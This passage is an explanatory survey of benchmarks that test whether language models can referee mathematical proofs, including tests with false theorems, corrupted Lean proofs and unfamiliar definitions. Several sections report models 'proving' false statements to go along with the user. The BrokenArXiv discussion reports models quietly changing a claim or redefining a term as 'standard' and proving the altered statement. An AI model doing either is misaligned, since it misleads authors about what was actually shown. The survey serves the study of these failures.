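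Naik and colleagues tested whether small models can find the right error at all, or only reject proofs on general suspicion. Their data had grades but didn't record where the errors were, so they had GPT-5 Mini explain the error in each of 140 flawed proofs, using a correct solution and the grading rubric. They checked 15 of these explanations by hand. They then had Claude Code, an AI coding agent, revise a set of prompts to maximize the number of proofs for which at least one prompt led gpt-oss-120b to the explained error. A separate call to gpt-oss-120b judged whether the error found matched the explanation.

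The search ended with 12 prompts that together found the right error in 137 of the 140 proofs. No single prompt found all of these errors, and the harshest, "Extreme Skeptic", found 108. One prompt takes advantage of the models' habit of filling in missing arguments by telling the model to repair the proof and to reject it if the repair takes any real work.

With the same prompts, the smaller gpt-oss-20b reported errors in 137 proofs and Qwen3.5-35B in 90, and about 85% of these matched GPT-5 Mini's explanations. So the small models have much of the mathematical ability the task requires. The result is weaker evidence of how well they would referee, because Claude Code tuned the prompts on these same proofs and a proof counted as a success if even one of the 12 prompts found the error. An author would receive all 12 reports without knowing which to believe, and some prompts raised false alarms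 on up to 37% of valid proofs.

### Writing proofs and checking them

Kong and colleagues found only a partial link between how well a model writes proofs and how well it checks them. When GPT-5.5 wrote proofs for 245 problems, 94 failed, but only two of those failed because of a structural error, such as a missing case. As a referee, it accepted 25 proofs with structural errors. A model can apparently avoid a kind of error in its own proofs and still miss it in someone else's. The counts don't measure the gap between GPT-5.5's writing and its refereeing, though, because the other models' proofs may have contained many more structural errors.

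A fairer comparison uses 31 qualifying-exam problems on which Kong and colleagues tested the models as both writers and referees. Models that wrote better proofs were also better at rejecting flawed ones (rank correlation 0.78) but tended to be worse at accepting valid ones (−0.49), so some of their advantage in catching errors probably comes from strictness. Across both refereeing tasks combined, writing ability correlated only weakly with refereeing ability (0.21).

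Pandit and colleagues are more optimistic, concluding that checking tends to be easier than solving. When GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 judged the steps in their own solutions, the share they judged correctly was nearly always larger than the share they had written correctly. But that is a low bar, because a model that wrote 60% of its steps correctly could judge 60% of them correctly just by marking every step as correct.

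### False theorems

A referee also has to consider whether the theorem is true. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) tested how models respond when asked to prove a false one. They took problems from 2025 high-school contests and had GPT-5 mini change each into a plausible false statement. For example, one original problem was to prove that a certain polynomial has a non-real root, and the altered version was to prove that all its roots are real. A former IMO medalist checked and refined the 501 statements. A panel of model judges classified the replies and agreed with human labels 95% of the time.

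GPT-5 "proved" 28.5% of the false statements, the lowest rate of the 11 models, while DeepSeek-V3.1 "proved" 70%. On statements that required a full proof, GPT-5's rate was 38%. GPT-5 also did worse on harder theorems, accepting the false version 47% of the time when it could not prove the original and 21% of the time when it could.

The models were partly following the user's lead. When Petrov and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to disprove the same statements, it tried to in 98% of cases, although it had "proved" more than half of them when asked for a proof. Telling a model to check the statement first helped, cutting DeepSeek-V3.1's rate of "proving" false statements to about 36%. A submitted paper also presents its theorem as true, so anyone using a model as a referee should tell it that the theorem may be false.

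The best models have since improved a great deal. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar test called BrokenArXiv, whose current version uses claims that recent research papers have refuted. In the August 2026 edition, none of GPT-6 Astra's 168 responses claimed to prove a false statement. Of these, 77 identified the statement as false, and the other 91 acknowledged that the model could not find a proof. The second answer is honest but of little use to an author who wants to know whether a theorem is wrong.

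Other recent models are less careful. BrokenArXiv gives three points for identifying the claim as false, two for admitting failure or openly changing the claim, one for quietly changing it, and none for a false proof. A model that always admitted failure would score 67%. In October, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 80% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 78%, but the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 58% and Gemini 4 Argon only 40%. Yet Gemini 4 Argon answered 83% of that month's research-level questions correctly in a companion test, so a model can be very good at solving problems and still often give proofs of false claims.

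### Corrupted Lean proofs

The tests so far use proofs in ordinary mathematical language. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) contains 250 pairs of Lean proofs for contest-style problems, with one correct and one wrong proof in each pair. Claude Opus 4.5 produced the wrong versions in five ways, including changing a single detail, adding comments that defend a faulty argument, and writing a long, sophisticated-looking proof that fails. The labels came from Lean, which accepted every correct proof and rejected every wrong one except 50 that were Python code rather than Lean proofs.

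Models did poorly without Lean. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of those tested, gave the correct proof the higher score in 70% of pairs. When it saw both proofs together, it picked the correct one in 85% of pairs if that proof came first and in 70% if it came second. It was right in both orders for only 60% of pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. On pairs that differed by one small change, it was right in both orders 46% of the time, while GPT-5.2 scored 26%, close to chance.

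Models built to write Lean proofs were among the worst judges. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B picked the correct proof 95% of the time when it came first and 10% of the time when it came second, so it was mostly choosing whichever came first. Ulusan and colleagues suggest that such models learn only from correct proofs and are not trained to find mistakes. Some models trained to compare answers did better overall, but often by relying on how the answers looked. CompassJudger-14B always chose the Lean proof over Python code, but it chose correctly in only 2% of the pairs with a long faulty proof.

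The models compared two proofs rather than accepting or rejecting one, so these scores don't give rates of missed errors or false alarms. Ulusan and colleagues also did not score how well the models located errors. A Lean proof can fail for a reason that a human referee would not object to, such as treating an integer as a natural number. Nobody needs a model for this job, because Lean does it reliably in seconds, but the results suggest that having a model read a formal proof is not a substitute for running it.

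### Familiar definitions

All these tests are limited because they use definitions the models know well. For instance, AdvancedMathBench includes 33 undergraduate probability problems, but a model's results on them don't show whether it would accept the false step of splitting E_C[f+g] into E_C[f] + E_C[g].

The closest these tests come to an unfamiliar definition is a proof that uses an equivalent version of a familiar one. Intern-S2-Preview-35B rejected 17 valid proofs, including five of this kind. In an example from Kong and colleagues, it rejected a proof for building the Borel sets, a standard family of sets in probability theory, from closed intervals instead of open ones. GPT-5.5 made no mistakes of this type, but both constructions are in textbooks, so they probably appeared many times in its training data.

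More worryingly, Dekoninck and colleagues noticed that models given a false statement sometimes redefined one of its concepts, called the new meaning "standard", and proved the altered statement instead. In a paper that defines its own terms, the standard meaning may be the wrong one. To find out how often models make this substitution when they referee, researchers have to change the definitions.

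## Controlled tests on research papers with known errors

Research papers test how a model handles unfamiliar definitions better than contest proofs do. They define many of their own terms, and a lemma on page 20 may depend on a convention from page 3. For some papers, the authors later corrected an error or withdrew the paper because of one, so researchers can give a model the original version and check whether it reports the error.

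*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, an early test of this kind. It contains 83 papers from ten fields, with 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged, 37 of them in equations or proofs. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of all the errors, and only 6% of the errors it reported matched a known one. It did better on mathematics, finding 63% of the equation and proof errors at least once in four runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 36% by the same measure, and the other models in that comparison found less than 5%.

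An expert then reviewed the models' reports on a withdrawn mathematics paper that had a gap in the arguments for two central theorems. Both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reported errors only in Section 3, the one part the gap did not affect. o3 wrongly reported that the paper misquoted the Eichler–Shimura isomorphism, a result connecting topology with modular forms. Son and colleagues point out that this use of the result rarely appears online and that the formula may look different from its usual form. o3 seems to have compared the paper with the version it had memorized, which is the mistake one would expect with unfamiliar definitions.

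### What has improved since SPOT

Newer models find many more errors. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, without any special method, found over half of SPOT's equation and proof errors in mathematics and computer science. In the original test, o3 found 35% in a single run on the 48 cases that a reader can judge without the figures. The two results are not directly comparable, because the cases differ and the newer grader also accepts mathematically equivalent descriptions of an error. Son and colleagues chose recent papers to keep them out of the training data of the models of the time, but Gemini 3.1 Pro is newer, and its training data may have included the corrections.

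*K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, introduces a larger test called MathErrataBench. It has 200 preprints, mostly in numerical analysis, with 717 known issues. Most of the issues are known because the authors corrected them in later versions. GPT-6 Astra found 77% of the issues, including 45 of the 47 serious ones, which would take an essentially new proof or a much weaker result to fix. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 came next with 54% each.

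But MathErrataBench does not penalize false alarms. GPT-6 Astra made about 15 reports per paper, compared with 2 to 7 for the other models. Roughly 3 of the 15 matched a known issue, and the scores don't measure how many of the other 12 were real. Astra found every known issue in 46% of the papers, but it also described each one correctly, including its severity, in only 12% of the papers.

### ArxivMathGradingBench

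When authors replace a paper on arXiv, the site where mathematicians post papers before publication, they often add a comment explaining the change. Barkallah and colleagues built ArxivMathGradingBench by searching the comments on mathematics papers from 2023 to 2025 for words such as "error" or "flaw" together with "lemma", "theorem" or "proposition". A small model discarded comments about typos and formatting, and the researchers checked the rest by hand. In one comment, the author says the proof of Lemma 5 is wrong, that this affects the main result, and that "we do not know whether it is true".

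The resulting set contains 100 papers with 109 known errors. A model reads the uncorrected version of each paper and lists the location of each error it finds, such as "Lemma 5". Another model checks whether each location matches a known error.

Such errors are more natural than seeded ones, which researchers put into a paper on purpose. *FLAWS* (2025) used models to alter papers in ways that undermined a particular claim, then prompted a model to discard any error that reviewing models would find more than about 20% of the time. Detection rates on such a test depend partly on the filter.

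With natural errors, the list of known errors is incomplete, so the precision figures are lower bounds. Suppose a model reports five errors in a paper, and only the lemma that the author corrected is on the list. The model's measured precision is 20%, but if two of the other reports are also right, its true precision is 60%. Audits such as *To Err Is Human* (2025) avoid this problem by having experts check each reported error.

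The measured share of known errors that a model finds may be too high, because a report that gives the right location counts even if its reason is wrong. The test also leaves out errors that no author has noticed or admitted, which may be harder to find.

After eight runs, GPT-5.4 mini still missed roughly 40% of the known errors in the papers, and it reported several problems per paper that matched none of them. On contest solutions, the same model had missed only about 10% of the wrong steps.

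### Pseudo-formalization step by step

Those figures are roughly the same for plain prompting and for pseudo-formalization, Barkallah and colleagues' method of checking a proof module by module. The method uses the structure of a formal proof but keeps ordinary mathematical language.

1. A model rewrites the proof as modules with explicit premises. A module may inherit definitions from a larger one that contains it. Circular dependencies are not allowed.
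2. The model compares the rewrite with the original, looking for claims that it has strengthened, steps that it has dropped and arguments that it has added. If it finds any, it tries again.
3. The model checks each module separately. It takes the conclusions of earlier modules as given, but has to confirm that their assumptions hold and that each term has the same meaning in both places.
4. The model returns to the original proof and throws out objections that apply only to the rewrite. It also separates real errors from minor complaints, according to how strict the user wants it to be.
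5. The whole process runs several times, and the final list includes every error that any run reported.

For the false theorem about lower expectations, the rewrite would put the definition of E_C beside the equation E_C[f+g] = E_C[f] + E_C[g]. In a long paper the two might be many pages apart. But if the model replaced "lower expectation" with "expectation" in the premises while rewriting, the faulty step would look valid. Only the comparison in step 2 could catch the change, and the same model makes that comparison.

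Barkallah and colleagues tested the method on contest proofs, removing one part at a time. Without the judgment in step 4, the method did worse than plain prompting. Rewriting the proof and then checking it in a single pass still beat plain prompting, so some of the benefit comes from the clearer text. Judging single steps without the surrounding proof worked badly.

On ArxivMathGradingBench, pseudo-formalization found more of the known errors than plain prompting and made fewer reports that matched no known error. The advantage also appeared in tests of a weaker and a stronger version of GPT-5.4 on 35 of the papers.

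Barkallah and colleagues got more exact figures from a smaller test on 16 machine-written proofs from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians pose problems from their own research to see whether AI systems can prove them. Three proofs were correct, and the other 13 contained 24 errors that human referees had described in detail. A reported error counted only if it matched both the place and the reason the referees gave. In a single run with GPT-5.5, pseudo-formalization found 66% of the errors with 77% precision, while plain prompting found 54% with 76% precision. That is a difference of about three errors. Running pseudo-formalization several times raised the share of errors it found to 71%, but repeated runs barely helped plain prompting.

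In one of the 24 errors, the proof misstates the definition of a "boundary piece" from an existing theory, and the referees objected. A model can check such a definition against the literature, and the models in this test could search the web for cited definitions. They could not do this for definitions that a paper introduces itself. Barkallah and colleagues also kept only proofs on which the referees agreed, so the test leaves out borderline cases, which are probably more common in new formalisms.

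### Strict step-level verification

Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, takes step-by-step checking further. His agent splits a proof into single deductions and writes out each one in more detail. It must label each fact as coming from the proof itself, coming from outside, or routine. For every outside fact, it must give a proof or a precise source and explain why the fact applies.

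Each step begins as "open". The agent marks a step "verified" once everything the step uses has support, and "flawed" only if it can point to a specific false statement or invalid inference. It then rechecks the supposed flaw and reopens the step if the objection is mistaken. It accepts a proof only when every step is verified. It also rejects a proof after five rounds without progress, so a rejection may mean only that the agent could not complete a step.

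Sun tested the agent on 21 machine-written proofs from First Proof, 11 valid and 10 flawed, and compared it with three simpler ways of prompting the same underlying model. To count as correct on a flawed proof, a method also had to identify a step that was wrong. The table gives averages over three trials.

| Method | Failures on the 10 flawed proofs | False alarms on the 11 valid proofs |
|---|---|---|
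| One ordinary prompt | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| One strict prompt | 2 | 3.7 |
| Sentence by sentence | 1 | 2 |
| Step-level agent | 0 | 3 |

The ordinary prompts failed on both flawed and valid proofs, whereas the agent caught all ten flawed proofs and accepted eight of the eleven valid ones. Checking sentence by sentence, without the record of facts and sources, also gave 18 correct verdicts out of 21, with one fewer flaw caught and one fewer false alarm. With so few proofs, this is little evidence that the extra structure helps. Catching all ten flaws is also weak evidence of reliability, because a referee that misses one flawed proof in five would still catch all ten about 11% of the time.

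The flawed proof that all the simpler methods accepted contains an error that looks like standard knowledge. It relies on the rule that when one space covers another twice, the covering space has twice the Euler characteristic (a number describing a space's shape). The rule is valid for finite complexes, but the proof applies a version of it to infinite ones. Linearity of expectation is a similar case, since it holds for ordinary expectations but not for lower expectations.

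When Sun ran the agent ten more times on a shortened version of this proof, it rejected the proof nine times on the grounds that the faulty step contradicted earlier statements. That was not a good reason, because the step was part of a proof by contradiction, which is supposed to reach a contradiction. An author who followed the agent's explanation might not have found the false rule.

Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when Sun simply asked it to find flaws or nontrivial gaps. Sun suspects that Gemini had seen First Proof solutions or discussions in training, since they are public. He had discarded his own agent's runs when their logs mentioned such material, but this filter cannot remove what a model learned in training. Gemini may also be the better referee, and the test cannot separate these explanations.

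### A literal definition and an unstated convention

All three of the agent's false alarms involved conventions that the proofs did not state. Two concerned a problem about kernel matrices, which record how similar each pair of data points is. In the problem, a matrix K is positive semi-definite, meaning that xᵀKx is at least 0 for every vector x. The proofs take the reciprocals of K's diagonal entries, and the agent objected that a diagonal entry can be 0.

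The agent was right about the definition. If K has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), then xᵀKx is the square of x's first entry, which is never negative, yet K's second diagonal entry is 0 and has no reciprocal. Human experts accepted the proofs because the kernels people use in practice normally have strictly positive diagonals.

The third false alarm was similar. Specialists in one area of geometry assume the groups they study are linear, meaning they consist of matrices, but the general definition does not require this. When Sun supplied this assumption and a sketch of the reference solution, the agent accepted the proof. Because the agent received both, it is hard to say how much the assumption alone helped.

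These objections count as false alarms only because specialists agree on what the author left out, and in a new formalism there is no such agreement yet. Suppose an author working with sets of pairs (m, b) writes that adding a constant c to a payoff always adds c to its value, but has in mind only measures whose total is 1. A referee who reads this literally can answer with the earlier two-pair example, in which adding ½ raised the value by 1. The referee has found a missing hypothesis, which the author can add to repair the statement.

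Literal reading is therefore probably better for a new formalism, even if it produces many objections that one extra line would answer. A model that borrows a convention from the nearest familiar field might assume a condition the author never intended and accept a step that fails without it. Sun's agent runs some risk of this because its second look at a flaw is meant to dismiss objections that depend on an unstated standard convention. If the formalism has no standard conventions, the agent can only guess what the author intended.

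### Errors that are hard to see

The errors a referee is likely to miss also depend on how models go wrong when they write proofs. In *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026) read the First Proof mathematicians' comments on failed attempts and found four kinds of failure: invented citations, "smuggled" premises, silent changes to the problem, and local steps that do not fit together. They then examined eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and fairly small model, on three of the problems.

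Invented citations are the easiest to catch, because a referee can look them up. The eight proofs contained 22 citations, and Banerjee and Bhattacharjee could not confirm that any of them was invented. Yet all eight proofs contained a smuggled premise, an important claim that the model used without justifying it. One proof called the equivalence of two probability measures in quantum field theory "a fundamental result" but cited no source for it. The claim is false in three dimensions, though the rest of the proof follows correctly from it.

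Phrases such as "fundamental result" and "standard argument" can alert a referee to possible problems. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee searched for these phrases automatically and had a model judge the sentences the search found. The model confirmed five sentences as problems, and all five were real, but they came from only four of the eight proofs.

The wording of the other four proofs gave no clue to the error. One expanded a power of a sum by the usual rule of algebra, which needs correction terms in that theory. Another applied a real theorem in a setting it does not cover. To catch these errors, a referee has to know or look up the conditions of each rule and compare them with the definitions in the proof. The sample is tiny, and the reference standard was a single manual audit, but the larger MathErrataBench also suggests that such errors are hard to find. The 11 models tested on it found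 on average 44% of the missing or violated premises, compared with 53% of the broken proof steps.

A proof can also be wrong when every local step is right. In one First Proof attempt, a model correctly showed that it could smooth a surface near each corner, but never checked that the separate constructions agreed where they overlapped. A referee who approves the steps one at a time may miss this gap.

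Silent changes to the problem are especially relevant when definitions are new. One First Proof question concerned "interpolation" versions of certain polynomials, and in some attempts the model replaced them with the better-known ordinary versions. The resulting problem has a known answer, so a referee who checks only whether the argument is valid could accept the proof. For their First Proof test, Barkallah and colleagues added a separate check that the proof addresses the problem as posed. Here, that check works only if the referee notices that the word "interpolation" changes the definition.

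## Controlled tests that change the definitions

An experimenter can measure the effect of unfamiliar definitions by keeping the mathematics the same and changing only its presentation. If a model does worse on the changed version, the presentation is responsible, provided the change did not also make the problem harder. Several groups have run such experiments or similar ones. Most asked models to write proofs or answer questions, but two also asked models to find errors.

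### New names for known mathematics

The mildest change is to rename everything. Li did this with the arithmetic exercises of the Natural Number Game, scrambling the names of every definition, operator, axiom and theorem at five strengths, from about 2% of the characters replaced to all of them. Five models attempted each of the 68 theorems five times in every version, including the original, and Lean checked their proofs.

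The table gives p-values for the effect of renaming on each model's accuracy and response time. A p-value is the chance of seeing differences between the versions at least as large as those observed if renaming had no effect, so a small p-value suggests a real effect.

| Model | Accuracy (p-value) | Response time (p-value) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.024 | 0.0004 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
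| GPT-5 | 0.086 | 0.0001 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.16 | below 0.0001 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 0.31 | below 0.0001 |

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Li classes as general models, proved fewer theorems after the renaming. The other three are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and their accuracy did not change significantly. Li concludes that their accuracy stayed the same, but this is slightly too strong for GPT-5, because a p-value of 0.086 from five runs is compatible with a modest real drop.

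All five models took longer. Li thinks they had to search more or reconstruct the meaning of the names. The delay may also be partly because models process text in short pieces, and a random string usually breaks into more pieces than a word like "add".

The models may have recognized arithmetic under its new names. None of their answers mentioned the connection, but Li accepts that a model could still have made it. He considers entirely new axiom systems a stricter test.

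Partly scrambled names sometimes hurt performance more than fully scrambled ones, a side result that may matter more for refereeing. The remaining fragments may have suggested the wrong idea. If so, an author whose proof is about lower expectations might get a better report by replacing that term with a meaningless name.

### Equivalent definitions

Terence Tao's Lean companion to his textbook *Analysis I* builds many standard objects from scratch. For example, it defines its own natural numbers and defines n ≤ m to mean that m = n + a for some natural number a. Mathlib has its own versions of these objects and many proved facts about them. Most models that write Lean proofs learned from Mathlib.

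*TAOBENCH* (Taylor, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 150 of Tao's exercises in two forms. One form uses Tao's definitions and includes every definition needed to state the exercise, while the other uses Mathlib's definitions. The benchmark counts an exercise as solved if at least one attempt passes Lean, allowing 128 attempts for specialized provers and 8 for general models.

| Model | Attempts | Tao's definitions | Mathlib's definitions | Drop (points) |
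|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 128 | 49% | 73% | 23 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 128 | 37% | 71% | 33 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 128 | 41% | 69% | 28 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, without written reasoning | 128 | 38% | 55% | 17 |
| Kimina-Prover-8B | 128 | 22% | 50% | 28 |
| GPT-5.1 | 8 | 52% | 65% | 13 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 46% | 61% | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8 | 47% | 70% | 23 |

The specialized provers lost 26 points on average. Taylor and colleagues argue that the exercises are not inherently harder in Tao's form. On the 35 exercises that need none of his special definitions, the provers solved 67% in his form and 68% in Mathlib's. On the 34 that need ten or more, they solved 6% in his form and 53% in Mathlib's. Exercises with many definitions are therefore somewhat harder in either form, but the drop is much larger in Tao's.

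This is good evidence that the provers depend on Mathlib, but it doesn't show that they misunderstand new definitions, because Tao's form can also require more work. One exercise is to prove that if P(m + 1) always implies P(m), and P(n) is true, then P(m) is true for every m up to n. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B proved the Mathlib version in 64 of 128 attempts and Tao's version in none. It could cite standard facts about addition and order from Mathlib, but with Tao's definitions it had to prove such facts first. This makes the proof of the same theorem longer, and a person would need more time for it too.

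Sometimes the new definition is easier to work with. Tao defines the limit of a function with ε and δ, as most students first learn it, whereas Mathlib uses filters, which are more abstract. By the squeeze theorem, a function trapped between two others with the same limit also has that limit. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved this theorem in two of 128 attempts with Tao's definition and never with Mathlib's.

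Taylor and colleagues also removed Tao's definitions from the prompt but left the exercises unchanged. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B's success rate fell from 49% to 30%. Kimina-Prover-8B's fell only from 22% to 20%, so it gained very little from seeing the definitions. The exercises that the provers could still solve needed either no special definitions or only a few that resembled Mathlib's, and many of the proofs used Mathlib's tools to get around the point of the exercise.

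General models seem better than specialized provers at using changed definitions. Of the 64 set theory exercises, GPT-5.1 solved 51 and Goedel-Prover-V2-32B solved 52 with Mathlib's definitions. With Tao's definitions, GPT-5.1 solved 41 and the prover solved 25, although the prover had sixteen times as many attempts.

Building the test also involved a little refereeing. GPT-5.1 translated each exercise into Mathlib's terms, and a separate call to GPT-5.1 checked whether the two statements were equivalent, rejecting 154 candidate translations. Human reviewers then examined the 150 that had passed and marked 11 as needing correction, though the main text reports 33 issues, many of them subtle. In those 11 cases, GPT-5.1 missed a mismatch between an unfamiliar definition and a familiar one, even though its only task was to compare them. Nobody seems to have checked how many of the 154 rejections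 were mistaken.

### A proof language defined in the prompt

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) extends a 2025 paper that introduced ProofGrid, a set of tests that includes writing and checking proofs. Most of the proofs are in NDL, a small language for propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". The logic is standard, but models had hardly any chance to learn NDL in training, so the prompt defines the language in a few pages and gives examples.

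The main checking test has 300 short proofs, half of them flawed. Some errors were inserted deliberately, and others come from models' own attempts at proofs. The model being tested has to accept or reject each proof and report the first error in any it rejects. Software determines the correct answers, so the scores do not depend on a human or model judge.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou score written proofs in two ways. The strict score requires a proof to follow NDL's rules exactly. The lenient score allows small slips in notation or in applying a rule when the logic is sound.

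| Model | Checking: verdict | Checking: verdict and first error | Writing: strict | Writing: lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 94% | 92% | 99% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 92% | 84% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94% | 92% | 93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 86% | 62% | 92% |
| o3 | 92% | 82% | 53% | 80% |
| o4-mini | 87% | 79% | 30% | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 47% | 23% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 23% | 10% | 15% |

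The best models refereed short proofs in a new notation very well. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 never pointed to the wrong error when they rejected a flawed proof. o3 correctly rejected about 30 flawed proofs without correctly reporting the first error. GPT-4o's verdicts were no better than chance.

The gap between the two writing scores shows how often a model reasoned correctly but broke the rules in the prompt. In many of these cases, the model replaced NDL's convention with a more common one. For instance, the prompt specifies that A & B & C means A & (B & C), but in one proof Gemini 2.5 Pro grouped the first two terms, so its otherwise sound argument failed the strict check.

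Performance was much worse on a harder set of 50 proofs, each between 720 and 987 lines long. Nine contained one seeded error and the other 41 were valid, so accepting every proof would have been right 82% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the right verdict on 69%, GPT-5.2 on 66%, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 52% and GPT-5.4 on 48%. GPT-5.4 was wrong about 26 proofs, and since only nine were flawed, at least 17 of those mistakes were false alarms. These proofs use the same notation as the short ones, so most of the decline must come from their length and nested assumptions.

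### Replacing the given definition with a familiar one

ProofGrid also comes closest so far to showing how a model referees under a definition that conflicts with a more familiar one. The prompt defines two formulas as complementary if either is the negation of the other, so B and ¬B ("not B") are complementary in either order. NDL's disjunctive syllogism rule derives q from "p or q" and a formula complementary to p. For example, it derives A from "A or ¬B" and B.

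Many logic textbooks state this rule with a negation instead, so that removing ¬B from "A or ¬B" requires ¬¬B. Models sometimes applied that version and rejected valid steps, even though the first paragraph of the prompt gave the correct definition. GPT-5 rejected the step above because, it wrote, B is not complementary to ¬B, and GPT-5.2 and Grok-4 made similar objections. Arkoudas and Batzoglou report that every model made this mistake at some point.

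GPT-5 also missed an error. Another NDL rule turns ¬(¬B & A) into "¬¬B or ¬A", and replacing ¬¬B with B takes a separate step. GPT-5 correctly objected when three proofs skipped this step, but it accepted the same omission in a fourth. Skipping the step is harmless in ordinary logic, where B and ¬¬B are equivalent, but NDL's rules do not allow it.

The models were inconsistent about complements too. GPT-5.2 objected to the symmetric reading in several proofs, accepted it without comment in at least four others, and in another correctly explained that B is complementary to ¬B. Arkoudas and Batzoglou report that models accepted such steps more often than they objected.

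This suggests that the models have both meanings available and slip between them, rather than applying one wrong concept everywhere. Repeated checking may therefore help catch mistakes. But Arkoudas and Batzoglou compared different proofs rather than repeated runs on the same proof, so the same proof might still trigger the same mistake every time. GPT-5.2 also explained a definition correctly in one proof and failed to apply it in another.

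Some false alarms were easy to recognize. GPT-4.1 once rejected a valid proof, then concluded at the end of its long error report that the proof was correct. DeepSeek-V3's error reports averaged 281 characters when it was right to reject a proof and 424 when the proof was valid. The strongest models raised too few false alarms to show whether report length is a useful signal.

### Reworded logic

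In *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover*, Borah, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) report a much larger effect from changing only the wording. They rewrote reasoning problems in ways meant to preserve their logic. On first-order logic, which adds "all" and "some" to propositional logic, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 98% to 56%, o4-mini's from 92% to 68%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 82% to 69%. Asking GPT-5 to reason step by step reduced its drop from 42 points to 21, mainly because it did worse on the original problems. Two human evaluators averaged up to 99% on both versions.

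However, some of the rewrites change the meaning. In one example, Borah and colleagues replace "Humans are mammals" with a sentence denying that, if something is not an animal, then some human is not a mammal. In logic, denying "if X, then Y" means asserting X and denying Y. The new sentence therefore keeps the original claim that all humans are mammals but adds the claim that something is not an animal.

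The family puzzles have a similar problem. They treat "A is the brother of B" as equivalent to "A is the husband of B's sister-in-law", but the sister-in-law could be the sister of B's wife. A model that doesn't conclude that A is B's brother is right, but may be marked wrong. It isn't clear how many questions have such faults, so part of the measured drop may come from errors in the answer key. Other parts of the test add work, for example by replacing numbers with coded strings or inserting detours into a route. The study also scored only final answers, so it provides little evidence about refereeing.

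### Finding errors in arguments about Lojban

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested error detection, although not in proofs. Part of its dataset concerns Lojban, an invented language with a formal grammar that software can check. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote arguments about which of two Lojban sentences was grammatical. Two experienced Lojban speakers marked the errors in each argument, sentence by sentence, and Recchia and colleagues kept only the sentences on which both speakers agreed. Five models then judged those sentences.

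Lojban is a useful substitute for an unfamiliar formalism because its rules are precise but models have seen far less of it than of English. The table compares results on Lojban with results on arguments about surgery, which Recchia and colleagues collected and scored in much the same way. Recchia and colleagues treat "correct" as the positive class, so the table converts their figures into missed errors and false alarms.

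| Referee | Lojban: missed errors | Lojban: false alarms | Surgery: missed errors | Surgery: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8% | 30% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9% | 40% | 20% | 13% |
| o3-mini | 10% | 33% | 15% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 17% | 23% | 5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41% | 17% | 52% | 6% |
| Human experts | 13% | 1% | 10% | 9% |

The human figures come from smaller samples. For Lojban they describe one expert, and for surgery the majority vote of three clinicians.

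Three of the models missed slightly fewer Lojban errors than the expert did, but every model raised false alarms about three to six times as often on Lojban as on surgery. If 30 of 100 sentences were flawed, 57% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's flags would be right, compared with 97% of the expert's. When explaining errors, the expert gave the same reason as the reference annotation for 87% of the flawed sentences, and all the models scored well below that.

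Unfamiliar material may therefore make a model flag too many errors rather than too few. In the citation checks by Kim and colleagues, GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate also rose on papers newer than its training data. But the Lojban and surgery arguments differ in error rate as well as familiarity. About 62% of the Lojban sentences were flawed, against 31% of the surgery sentences, and a referee who finds many errors in an argument may start to doubt the rest of it.

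### From proving to refereeing

Neither Li nor Taylor and colleagues measured how well models referee, and how their results apply to refereeing is debatable. Refereeing is easier in one respect, because the author has already found the argument. A referee of the backward induction proof would only have to check the basic facts about addition and order, whereas Goedel-Prover-V2-32B had to discover and prove them. If missing library facts explain much of the drop on TaoBench, performance should drop less in refereeing.

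But when a prover misreads a definition, Lean rejects the attempt, and Taylor and colleagues needed only one success in 128 tries. A referee has no such check, so a report based on a misread definition looks like any other. Proving ability also doesn't guarantee that a model can check proofs. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B did well on the exercises in Mathlib's form, but it was among the worst judges of Lean proofs in the test by Ulusan and colleagues.

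The age of the models is another reason for caution. The Lojban results come from models released in late 2024 and early 2025, and the newest models in TaoBench date from late 2025. ProofGrid tests slightly newer models, up to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Since then, models have become much better at finding errors in research papers. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro had smaller drops on TaoBench, and reasoning models' accuracy stayed steady after renaming, which suggests that unfamiliar presentation also matters less as models improve. The mistakes with complementary formulas are harder to dismiss, because GPT-5.2 made them while judging 95% of the short proofs correctly.

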